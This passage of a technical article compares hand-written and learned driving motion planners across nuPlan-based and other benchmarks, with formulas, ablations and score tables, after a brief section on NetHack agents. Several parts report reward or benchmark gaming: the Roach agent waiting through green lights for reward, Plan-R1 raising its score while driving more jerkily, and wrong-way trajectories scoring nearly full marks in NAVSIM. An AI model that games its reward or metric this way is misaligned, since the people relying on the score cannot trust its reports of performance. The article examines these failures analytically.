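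The routines also made learning faster. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, with the same number of training updates for each set of actions. One, Qwen-3.5-4B, reached an average dungeon level of 1.54 with primitive actions and 5.51 with the routines. When it learned to imitate a larger model before reinforcement learning, it reached 5.86, with an average score of 1,016. AutoAscend's average game earned about eight times as many points but reached only about half the depth. The comparison is rough because Cupiał and colleagues used an older version of the task without the contest's changing characters, but it is another reason not to judge NetHack agents by score alone.

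Cupiał and colleagues removed one group of routines at a time to see how agents would perform without them. Agents that could also use primitive actions generally lost less performance than agents that had only the routines. In one game, GPT-5 landed in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, which none of the 78 routines could do. After several failed attempts with the routines, it used primitive actions to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to exploring. AutoAscend can escape from a vault only because its developers anticipated vaults.

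The researchers selected that game as an example, so it doesn't show how often a model recovers this well. Agents with both the primitive actions and the routines cost more than twice as much to run as agents with only the routines, and on average they made slightly less progress.

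## A hand-written driving planner that beat learned ones

Two years after AutoAscend's victory, a largely hand-written program won a simulated driving contest against 24 other teams, many of which used learned planners. Its core is a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000 for following the car in front.

### What a motion planner does

A self-driving car's software usually works in stages. Perception detects the lanes and the other road users, and prediction estimates where those road users will go. The motion planner then outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, with a time for each. A controller converts it into steering and acceleration.

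Developers test planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the software replays a recorded human drive and measures how far the planner's trajectory is from the human's. The planner never controls the car, so its mistakes don't change where the car goes. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car. If the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the planner has to plan its next move from there.

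Many learned planners train by imitating human drivers, and an open-loop test measures almost exactly that. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that planners that do better on this test can drive worse. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that receives only the car's own recent motion and the centreline of its route, with no information about other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test, the best of the planners they compared, but only 54 when it had to drive among simulated cars. Its small errors built up until the car left the road.

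The old car-following formula had the opposite result, scoring 38 in the open-loop test and 77 in the closed-loop test. In one scenario it took a different lane from the human driver, which ruined its open-loop score even though it stayed safely on the road.

### The nuPlan benchmark

These scores come from nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recordings of human drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the recordings, which cover 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore and include no night driving or heavy rain. Each simulation starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds.

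The closed-loop test has two versions. In the non-reactive version, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the planner's car is now in their way. In the reactive version, a hand-written driver model controls the other vehicles so they can respond, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

The score for a scenario is a weighted average multiplied by four penalties. The penalties are for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. Each equals 1 if the car did nothing wrong and 0 if it failed, with a middle value of 0.5 for some collisions and wrong-way driving. The weighted average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

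Suppose a car keeps a safe distance and obeys the speed limit, but gets only 80 percent of the marks for progress and brakes too sharply to pass the comfort test. Its score is

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 13/16 = 0.81

or 81 points. If it also drives into another car, the whole scenario usually scores zero. A planner's final score is its average over all scenarios, so a handful of crashes can cost as much as slightly timid driving everywhere.

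### The Intelligent Driver Model

The car-following formula is called the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It calculates how hard a car should accelerate:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the safety margin. The developer chooses v₀, s\*, the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ.

Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15. The vehicle in front is 30 metres away, the safety margin is 15 metres, a is 1 m/s² and δ is 4. Then

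1 × [ 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (15/30)² ] = 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s²

so the car speeds up gently. On an empty road the last term would disappear and the car would accelerate at 0.80 m/s². If the gap shrank to 10 metres, the last term would grow to 2.25 and the car would brake at about 1.45 m/s².

The formula controls only the car's speed. For steering, a search through the map finds a sequence of lanes along the route, and the car follows their centreline. nuPlan also uses this model to drive the other vehicles in its reactive traffic.

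### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

When Dauner and colleagues tuned the IDM, they could not find one target speed that suited every scenario. The car either drove too aggressively in some or made too little progress in others. Their solution was to try several speeds and compare them. The resulting planner, PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), works as follows:

1. It searches the map for lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
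2. It forecasts the other road users for eight seconds by assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals with the IDM, from five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the speed limit) and three lateral positions (on the centreline or one metre to either side).
4. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, including the errors the controller will make in following it.
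5. It scores each simulated drive on traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. It selects the proposal with the highest score, unless it expects a collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes.

This emergency brake works only below 5 metres per second and slows the car at 4.05 m/s² (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026, *Mosaic*). From 5 metres per second, the car would stop in about three metres.

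On a road with a limit of 15 metres per second, the target speeds are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. A real car could take any speed in between and any position on the road, but the developers reduced this continuous range of actions to 15 hand-chosen ones. Each works much like an option in reinforcement learning. None is a lane change. Dauner and colleagues report that attempts to change lanes often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes.

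### Results on Val14

Dauner and colleagues also introduced Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. It covers 14 common types, such as turning left, waiting for a pedestrian and following another car, with up to 100 scenarios of each.

| Planner | Type | Reactive traffic | Non-reactive traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
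| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Replay of the human drive | Recording | 80 | 94 | 100 |

In reactive traffic, the plain IDM beat PlanCNN, the best earlier learned planner, by 5 points, and PDM-Closed beat PlanCNN by 20. PDM-Closed also beat the human recording there, but this doesn't mean that it drives better than people, because a recording can't respond when the cars around it behave differently from when it was made.

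The learned planners might have done better with different training. On the contest's official leaderboard, the organisers' version of Urban Driver scored 68 in reactive traffic, compared with 50 in Dauner and colleagues' experiments. The higher score is still far below the hand-written planner's 92.

The contest averaged the two closed-loop scores with the open-loop score, on which PDM-Closed did badly. Based on its Val14 scores, it would have averaged about 76, compared with the runner-up's 87. The winning entry therefore included a learned network that predicts the human driver's path, and scored 90. This network could change only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use, so it roughly doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

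Dauner and colleagues also tested letting the network correct the whole trajectory, and the reactive score fell from 92 to 58. The learned part helped win the contest only because its developers did not let it control the car.

### What the added choices contributed

Dauner and colleagues removed parts of PDM-Closed one at a time and measured the effect in reactive traffic.

| Version | Score | Time per step |
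|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 92 | 91 ms |
| Without lateral choices | 89 | 55 ms |
| Without speed choices | 88 | 64 ms |
| Without forecasting | 86 | 90 ms |

Both kinds of added action improved the driving. A loss of 3 points is equivalent to about 34 of the 1,118 scenarios going from a perfect score to zero. No single part accounts for the whole 15-point lead over the plain IDM, and even the weakest version in the table was 9 points ahead of it.

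Badly chosen extra actions slowed learning in the grid experiments of the 1990s. PDM-Closed doesn't learn, and it simulates every proposal before it acts, so a poor proposal mostly wastes computing time, as long as the simulation and scoring are good enough to reject it. This is probably why forecasting matters so much, since without a forecast the planner can't identify the proposals that would run into someone.

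The forecast is very crude, since it assumes that even a car braking for a red light will continue at its current speed. The forecast is often close enough over a few seconds of ordinary driving, and the planner can correct for errors when it plans again.

### How much the test favoured the planner

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed's scoring function "closely resembles" nuPlan's own. The planner therefore chose among its proposals by nearly the same criteria used to score it on the benchmark, while the learned planners in the 2023 comparison had mostly been trained to predict human driving. Some of PDM-Closed's lead could come from built-in knowledge of nuPlan's scoring rather than of driving.

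In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built 16 planners from textbook methods, which choose trajectories by their own costs instead of a copy of the benchmark's score. The best planner on the Val14 benchmark samples smooth paths around the route and takes the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. It scored 90.4 in reactive traffic and 90.0 in non-reactive, about 2 to 3 points below PDM-Closed.

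The check is imperfect because Look tuned the weights of these costs on 84 training scenarios using nuPlan's official score. Still, it suggests that copying the scoring function accounts for only a small part of PDM-Closed's 20-point lead over PlanCNN. Hand-written methods don't guarantee a good result, since the weakest of the 16 planners scored 74.6 in non-reactive traffic.

A high score can also hide poor driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined the learned planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning with a reward based on nuPlan's score. Training raised its score by 3.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic. The planner got better at staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit, but its sharpest changes in acceleration became sharper. The comfort score hardly changed, because it only records whether the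 car stays within fixed limits.

Zhu and colleagues found a more serious gap in NAVSIM, a related benchmark whose original score is named after the Predictive Driver Model. They compared 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on everything the score measures, but one of each pair drove on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way cars travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average and lost less than a hundredth of a point out of 100. nuPlan penalises wrong-way driving, but any hand-written score can leave out something important.

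PDM-Closed also receives a detailed map and the exact positions of everything around it. The recordings' labels are better than any a car could produce on the road, because the labelling software used later frames as well as earlier ones to locate each object. The learned planners on nuPlan get the same information, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It doesn't show which kind of planner would cope better with perception errors; Look tested that separately.

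Reactive traffic may also favor PDM-Closed, because the other cars follow the same IDM that PDM-Closed uses for its own proposals. This can't explain the original result, since PDM-Closed led PlanCNN by 20 points in non-reactive traffic too, but it may explain much of the lead over later learned planners. Diffusion Planner, which learned from human drives, trails PDM-Closed by 3 points in non-reactive traffic and by nearly 10 in reactive traffic. Neither kind of traffic is realistic, because recorded cars don't react to the planner and the IDM cars are unusually passive.

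### CaRL and the cost of a detailed reward

Some of the researchers behind PDM-Closed later built a learned planner that came close to its performance. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning, so it learned by driving in simulation instead of imitating recordings.

Earlier planners of this kind often had a lot of driving knowledge built into their rewards. Hand-written rules calculated the ideal speed, position and direction at each moment, and the agent earned points for matching them. One such agent, Roach, earned a steady reward for standing still at a red light, so it sometimes learned to wait through the green until the light turned red again.

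CaRL's reward at each step is much simpler:

r = (share of the route completed) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty)

The penalty factors are 1 when the car drives properly and smaller when it does something like speeding. A collision ends the attempt, so the car can't earn any more reward. The reward defines what the car should achieve, and the agent has to work out how.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in CARLA, another driving simulator. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of experiences the algorithm averages over in each update. Larger batches let training run on many more computers at once.

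| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with hand-written hints | 34 | 2 |
| Simple | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with small batches but did great harm with large ones, where the agent often ended up not driving at all because it could still collect points for being in the right position and facing the right way. This fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and later gets in the way, although even the simple reward included penalties that people chose.

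CaRL, a learned planner, scored 64 after training on 300 million samples of experience. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored 73 on the same test, but it receives information a real car would not have, including which kind of dangerous situation is about to occur.

On Val14, CaRL scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, slightly below PDM-Closed. It was about seven times faster, taking 14 milliseconds per step to PDM-Closed's 104. Jaeger and colleagues then changed the reward to match the weights in nuPlan's score and doubled the training to a billion samples. This version scored 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, making it the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both.

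The new reward gave CaRL the same kind of advantage that PDM-Closed already had from its scoring function. The improvement of about 2.5 points is close to the gap between PDM-Closed and Look's best planner. The amount of training doubled at the same time, so the new reward may account for only part of the improvement.

Another learned planner, GIGAFLOW, scored 93.8 in reactive traffic after training against copies of itself, without any recordings of human driving. That training took about a trillion samples. PDM-Closed needs no training, but writing it required people who understood both driving and the benchmark.

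### Hybrid planners

The highest scores on Val14 now belong to hybrids. The table combines results from Jaeger and colleagues and Le Large and colleagues.

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan's score | Learned | 93.9 | 93.1 |
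| Diffusion Planner with rules | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive\* | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Adding rules to Diffusion Planner raised its score by 10.5 points in reactive traffic. FlowDrive\*, which adds processing to FlowDrive's trajectories, scored 7.6 points higher than FlowDrive. Improving the learned part has helped less so far. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports a gain of 4.7 points over Diffusion Planner in reactive traffic, but is still 5 points behind PDM-Closed.

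Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* side by side. At each step, a hand-written check rejects any trajectory predicted to cause a collision within two seconds. Mosaic then scores the remaining trajectories with a function modelled on nuPlan's and picks the best one. If both planners' trajectories fail the check, which happened in only 0.12 percent of steps, the car brakes hard.

Le Large and colleagues tested the check and the choice of planner separately. The original PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. With Mosaic's stricter check, which works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard, they caused 17 and 15. The full system, which combines both planners with the check, caused 16 collisions, but its overall score was 0.8 points higher than that of the better planner alone. Without the check, the combined planners caused 40 collisions.

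They then looked at the 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, either because the simulation began with the car already in a crash or about to have one, or because the recording contained objects that weren't really there. Val14 therefore leaves little room for the best planners to improve, and differences of a point or so between them are weak evidence of which would drive better on a real road.

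## Driving planners in situations they were not designed for

PDM-Closed could score 92 on Val14 without changing lanes because hardly any of the scenarios require it. Drivers also encounter blocked lanes, roadworks and people who step out from behind a bus, and researchers have built several tests around such situations. PDM-Closed lost more than half its score on one of these tests, but on others hand-written planners beat most of the learned ones.

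### interPlan

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark made by adding obstacles, traffic or a new destination to ordinary nuPlan recordings. Its 80 scenarios are split evenly among eight kinds. In five, the car meets a construction zone, an accident, jaywalking pedestrians, a parked car it can squeeze past, or a parked car it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. In the other three, it has to change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic.

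The scoring follows nuPlan's with a few changes. The weighted average also includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes, and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scenario. Using the oncoming lane carries no penalty when the car needs it to pass an accident or a parked car. None of the planners had trained on these scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Accidents | Construction zones | Reached goal lane | No collision |
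|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 67 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 87 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 33 | 93 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with lane changes | Hand-written | 75 | 31 | 0 | 21 | 52 | 80 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 100 |

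The last two columns cover only the 30 lane-change scenarios.

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, still the highest among the existing planners. Its proposals can shift the car one metre to either side. That is often enough to get past a parked car that partly blocks the lane, and PDM-Closed scored 74 on those scenarios. It scored 0 at accident sites, where one metre is not enough. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), a paper on generating difficult traffic scenarios, reports that the planner brakes and stays where it is when every proposal breaks a rule.

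Waiting behind an accident is safe, like the delivery robot's stop at the police operation. interPlan scores both waiting and driving into the wreck as zero, so the score measures a planner's ability to get through and doesn't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

Even a score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed did. The overall score is the average over the eight kinds of scenario, and PDM-Closed got 62 on each of the three lane-change kinds by driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane. Those three kinds account for more than half of its total.

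It also scored lower than the plain IDM in scenarios with jaywalkers, 48 points to 66. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that it evaluates its speed choices only two seconds ahead, and in two scenarios the collision was unavoidable once the pedestrian came within that range. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped.

The learned planners started lower and mostly lost a larger share of their scores. GameFormer, which had nearly matched the IDM on Val14, dropped from 75 to 11. The worst two, Urban Driver and GC-PGP, output positions directly, while the best, DTPP, uses a learned cost function to choose among sampled trajectories. PDM-Open, the small network that ignores other traffic, got past one parked car, but only because it failed to follow a bend in the road. interPlan is good evidence that PDM-Closed doesn't generalise to these situations,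 but it is no evidence that these learned planners generalise better.

### Adding one action

The two IDM rows in the table are close to an ablation of a single hand-written action. The second version adds MOBIL, a rule from traffic research for deciding when a lane change is safe and worthwhile. MOBIL allows a lane change only if the car behind in the new lane would have to brake less sharply than a set limit.

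Suppose the planner's car is doing 10 metres per second and wants to move in 10 metres ahead of a car doing 15, which is also that car's target speed. With the IDM settings used earlier (a safety margin of 15 metres and an acceleration limit of 1 m/s²), the car behind would react with

1 × [ 1 − (15/15)⁴ − (15/10)² ] = −2.25 m/s²

which is moderate braking. If the limit is 3 m/s², MOBIL approves. But the calculation assumes that the other driver will start braking. At these speeds the gap closes in two seconds if the driver does nothing.

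In Hallgarten and colleagues' interPlan, some cars brake as soon as another car enters their lane, but the assertive ones do nothing until it has merged completely. Some of MOBIL's crashes happened because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. Others happened because the steering controller made the car swing from side to side as it settled into the new lane.

The added lane-change action worked as its designers intended, raising the IDM's success at reaching the goal lane from 0 to 52 percent. However, the no-collision score fell from 100 to 80, equivalent to six crashes in the 30 scenarios. The total stayed at 31 because the IDM gained 21 points in construction zones, 10 on lane changes in light traffic and 9 in heavy traffic, but lost 40 in medium traffic. With ten scenarios of each kind, a few crashes can produce a swing that large, so the exact tie is partly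 luck. A passenger would probably not consider the two versions equal, since the one that never changes lanes had no lane-change crashes.

Hallgarten and colleagues also tried letting a language model decide when to use such actions. Once a second, the model reads a text description of the traffic and chooses whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. Before each choice, hand-written code removes options that make no sense, such as merging left where there is no left lane. PDM-Closed then computes the trajectory ten times a second.

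With the language model Llama-7B, this hybrid scored 53, 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone. It reached the goal lane 43 percent of the time, with a no-collision score of 87, and scored 20 at accident sites. The choice of language model made a large difference. The larger Llama-13B scored 48, and GPT-3.5 scored 40, slightly worse than PDM-Closed alone. GPT-3.5 scored highest of the three in construction zones, at 52, but only 25 for squeezing past parked cars, where PDM-Closed alone scored 74.

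The hybrid often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. All three versions scored 48 with jaywalkers, the same as PDM-Closed, which suggests that the language model did nothing to fix PDM-Closed's late reactions. When language models produced the trajectory without the hand-written planner, they scored between 16 and 22. These models are several years old, and much stronger ones might choose better.

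### Test14-hard and its selection

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced another common test of rare situations, Test14-hard, in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. To study long-tail situations, they ran PDM-Closed on 100 nuPlan scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst. They argue that their learned planner, PlanTF, generalises better in such situations. PlanTF scored about 73 points to PDM-Closed's 65 in non-reactive traffic, but trailed it by more than 13 points in reactive traffic.

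Choosing scenarios this way is unfair to PDM-Closed. Suppose planners A and B each fail completely on 10 of 100 scenarios, independently of each other, and drive the rest perfectly. A new test made up of the 20 scenarios on which A did worst will include all 10 of A's failures, so A scores 50. B fails on about two of the 20 and scores about 90, which is about 40 points higher than A even though the two planners are equally good.

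Look collects results for non-reactive traffic that give a rough idea of how large the effect is. PLUTO is a hybrid that adds a rule-based check to a learned planner.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.8 | 65.1 | −27.7 |
| Look's best planner on Val14 | Hand-written | 90.0 | 75.3 | −14.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 76.0 | −13.9 |
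| PLUTO | Hybrid | 92.9 | 80.1 | −12.8 |

The learned planner, the hybrid and Look's hand-written planner all lost 13 to 15 points, and PDM-Closed lost almost twice as many. The scenarios are therefore harder for all four planners, but roughly half of PDM-Closed's drop seems to come from the scenarios being the ones it handled worst. It is hard to blame the drop on hand-written rules in general, because Look's planner held up about as well as the learned one.

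A planner's lowest scores can also come from simulation faults or ordinary driving rather than rare or difficult situations. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios on which PDM-Closed scored below 60, none of which required a lane change in traffic. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault because the car began off the road or too close to something, or an object suddenly appeared. In eight more, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, such as by running a red light. Another 13 were basic mistakes in ordinary driving, like getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars.

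### Repairing PDM-Closed with more rules

If PDM-Closed fails because it lacks certain actions, a developer can add them. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAD-LAD* and found another limitation. PDM-Closed creates 15 new proposals at every step, but they all follow paths computed once, at the start of the scenario. It never computes new paths, even if something blocks the original ones or the car drifts away from them. A comment in its code shows that its developers meant to add more occasions for replanning.

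Their planner, RAD, makes five changes:

- It searches the map for paths again at every step.
- It also proposes trajectories along the neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
- It prefers trajectories that end closer to the destination.
- It adds a collection of typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, taken from human drives in nuPlan.
- When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area and for driving against the traffic.

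The table compares it with PDM-Closed and with LAD, a learned planner that uses a small language model and comes from the same paper. Traffic in the first two tests is reactive.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| LAD | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |

The new rules added 30 points on interPlan without making ordinary driving worse. A hybrid of RAD and LAD scored 74, so the learned part added only two points. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that scenarios in these benchmarks are often "hard" only because PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes or find a new path. They think better rules probably can't fix cases that depend on social norms or unclear rights of way.

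RAD's lane changes seem to have worked much better than MOBIL's. A likely reason is that RAD simulates each lane change before choosing it, compares it with staying in the lane, and repeats this at every step. The version with MOBIL simply directed the controller to steer into the next lane once the rule had approved a change. Hallgarten and colleagues note that most planners they tested had no good way to abandon a lane change.

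However, lane changes may not be the main reason for the gain on Test14-hard. When Ghosh and colleagues added the parts one by one on a separate set of ordinary scenarios, searching for new paths at every step raised the score by 1.2 points, while adding the neighbouring lanes raised it by only 0.1. This fits Hallgarten and colleagues' finding that the situations where PDM-Closed failed in ordinary recordings did not require lane changes.

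RAD contains some knowledge from data, because its collection of manoeuvres comes from clustering recorded human drives, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as having no learned components. They also report that RAD comes within 5.4 points of a human driver on Test14-hard, compared with 10.8 for PDM-Closed. These gaps compare the planners' scores in reactive traffic with a human score, 85.96, that Cheng and colleagues give for non-reactive traffic.

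RAD's developers designed the planner after interPlan came out and knew what kinds of obstacles the benchmark contained. RAD's 72 points therefore show that people can repair a hand-written planner once they know what it gets wrong, as DEC's engineers did with XCON, but not how RAD would handle a kind of obstacle its developers had not thought of.

### More realistic traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars, which follow the same formula as PDM-Closed, with cars controlled by a neural network trained on recorded traffic. These cars can edge around one another or give way at a junction, whereas IDM cars stick to the centre of their lane and respond only to the vehicle in front. To save computing time, the network controls only the cars most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

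The table shows scores on Test14-hard with three kinds of traffic. The first column combines results from Cheng and colleagues and Look.

| Planner | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 72.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human drive | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

With learned traffic, PDM-Closed lost 8 points and scored below both learned planners. It avoided major failures in 81 percent of the scenarios, close to Diffusion Planner's 84 percent. But it did acceptably on every core measure, including safety, comfort and progress, in only 47 percent of them, compared with 65 percent for Diffusion Planner and 67 percent for PlanTF.

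Peng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic traffic. The first column of the table supports the narrower claim that the ranking changed mainly because the IDM cars were removed, since every score with learned traffic is within about 2 points of the score with plain recordings. The IDM cars follow the same formula that PDM-Closed uses, but they are unfamiliar to a planner that learned from human drivers.

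The advantage also depends on the scenarios. On a random selection of the same 14 types, learned traffic lowered PDM-Closed's score only from 91.6 to 90.6 and raised Diffusion Planner's from 83.2 to 88.5. PDM-Closed remained the best planner in the comparison. More realistic traffic narrowed its lead in ordinary driving and reversed it only on the scenarios that Cheng and colleagues had chosen because PDM-Closed failed on them.

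### Work zones

People constructed interPlan and selected Test14-hard by a planner's failures, so neither is a natural sample of unusual situations. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), who include all four of RAD's developers, converted dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities into simulated scenes with cones, barriers and traffic. To check each reconstruction, they replayed the human driver's route and kept the scene only if the replay scored above 90. This left 2,201 scenes, and no planner had trained on them.

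| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic | Collision rate, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 31.3 | 51.8% |
| PLUTO without its rules | Learned | 32.7 | 40.3 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 53.0 | 53.7 | 2.2% |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 57.5 | 59.7 | 4.7% |

PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points in non-reactive traffic and by 13 to 36 in reactive traffic. The rules in PLUTO added about 25 points in non-reactive traffic. This is the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had claimed for long-tail situations, and it is based on far more scenes.

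Still, 53 is a poor score for a planner that gets 92 in ordinary driving. The main difficulty was the layout of the roadworks. When the researchers removed all moving traffic but left the cones and barriers, PDM-Closed's score rose by just 3 points. Cones often direct cars into a neighbouring lane or across the centre line, but PDM-Closed follows the centre of the lane on the map. In 27 percent of the scenes it left the lanes that the human driver had used. In others it made little progress, though it rarely hit anything.

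Some features of the test may have favoured PDM-Closed. nuPlan has detailed maps, while these scenes use OpenStreetMap, which is made by volunteers and often lacks lane widths. The missing detail could affect a planner that mainly needs the centreline less than a network trained on detailed maps, so part of the learned planners' deficit may come from the maps rather than the roadworks. The filter also tends to discard scenes in which the human driver had to brake hard or do something that nuPlan's scoring penalises, and those scenes may demand the most judgement.

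The researchers did not test RAD, so it is unclear how much its lane changes would have helped. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), which uses the CARLA simulator, also reports persistent difficulty in scenarios full of obstacles, although the hand-written PDM-Lite and the learned PlanT 2.0 scored fairly well overall, at 72.0 and 75.1.

### Textbook planners with a camera's view

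In all these tests, the planner receives the exact position of everything around it. A real car has to estimate these positions from its sensors, and hand-written rules might handle the errors badly. *Look* tested this with UniAD, a neural network that takes in camera images, detects other road users, forecasts their movements, and outputs a trajectory. *Look* kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its learned planner with each of the sixteen textbook planners in turn.

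The tests used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the route the car completes with how safely and comfortably it drives. Look used planner settings from another dataset without tuning them on HUGSIM.

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's own planner over 436 scenarios, and the other seven did worse. The best textbook planner scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. That textbook planner first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the car's speed and steering to avoid colliding with moving cars, whose positions UniAD forecasts.

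| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 |
| Steers at the planner's car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |

The textbook planner improves most on UniAD's planner when the other car is standing still or oncoming. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner does no better when the other car deliberately steers at it, because UniAD's forecasts don't predict the turn. The textbook planner avoids the place where the other car was forecast to be, and whether it gets hit depends on timing. UniAD's planner sets off faster, so in some of these scenarios it had already passed when the other car arrived.

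Greater caution doesn't explain the overall result. The gain was 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 where the textbook planner was much slower. Look also separated some planning errors from perception errors. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner caused those crashes. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and the cause is unclear.

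HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which probably helps a planner that tends to steer around obstacles. The best textbook planner on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, where searched paths lost points for cutting corners through the oncoming lane. UniAD is also just one learned system, and a newer one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios, ahead of every textbook planner.

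### Missing actions and false assumptions

Most of these results depend on whether the planner has both an action that would solve the problem and rules whose assumptions are true in that situation.

| Situation | Does the planner have the action it needs? | Do its assumptions hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed in ordinary traffic | Yes | Mostly | 92 on Val14 |
| PDM-Closed at an accident | No | Yes | Stops and scores 0 |
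| IDM with MOBIL, considerate drivers | Yes | Yes | Generally changes lanes well |
| IDM with MOBIL, assertive drivers | Yes | No | Some collisions |
| Best textbook planner, standing car | Yes | Mostly | Gains 18.8 points |
| Best textbook planner, car that steers at it | Possibly | No | No gain |

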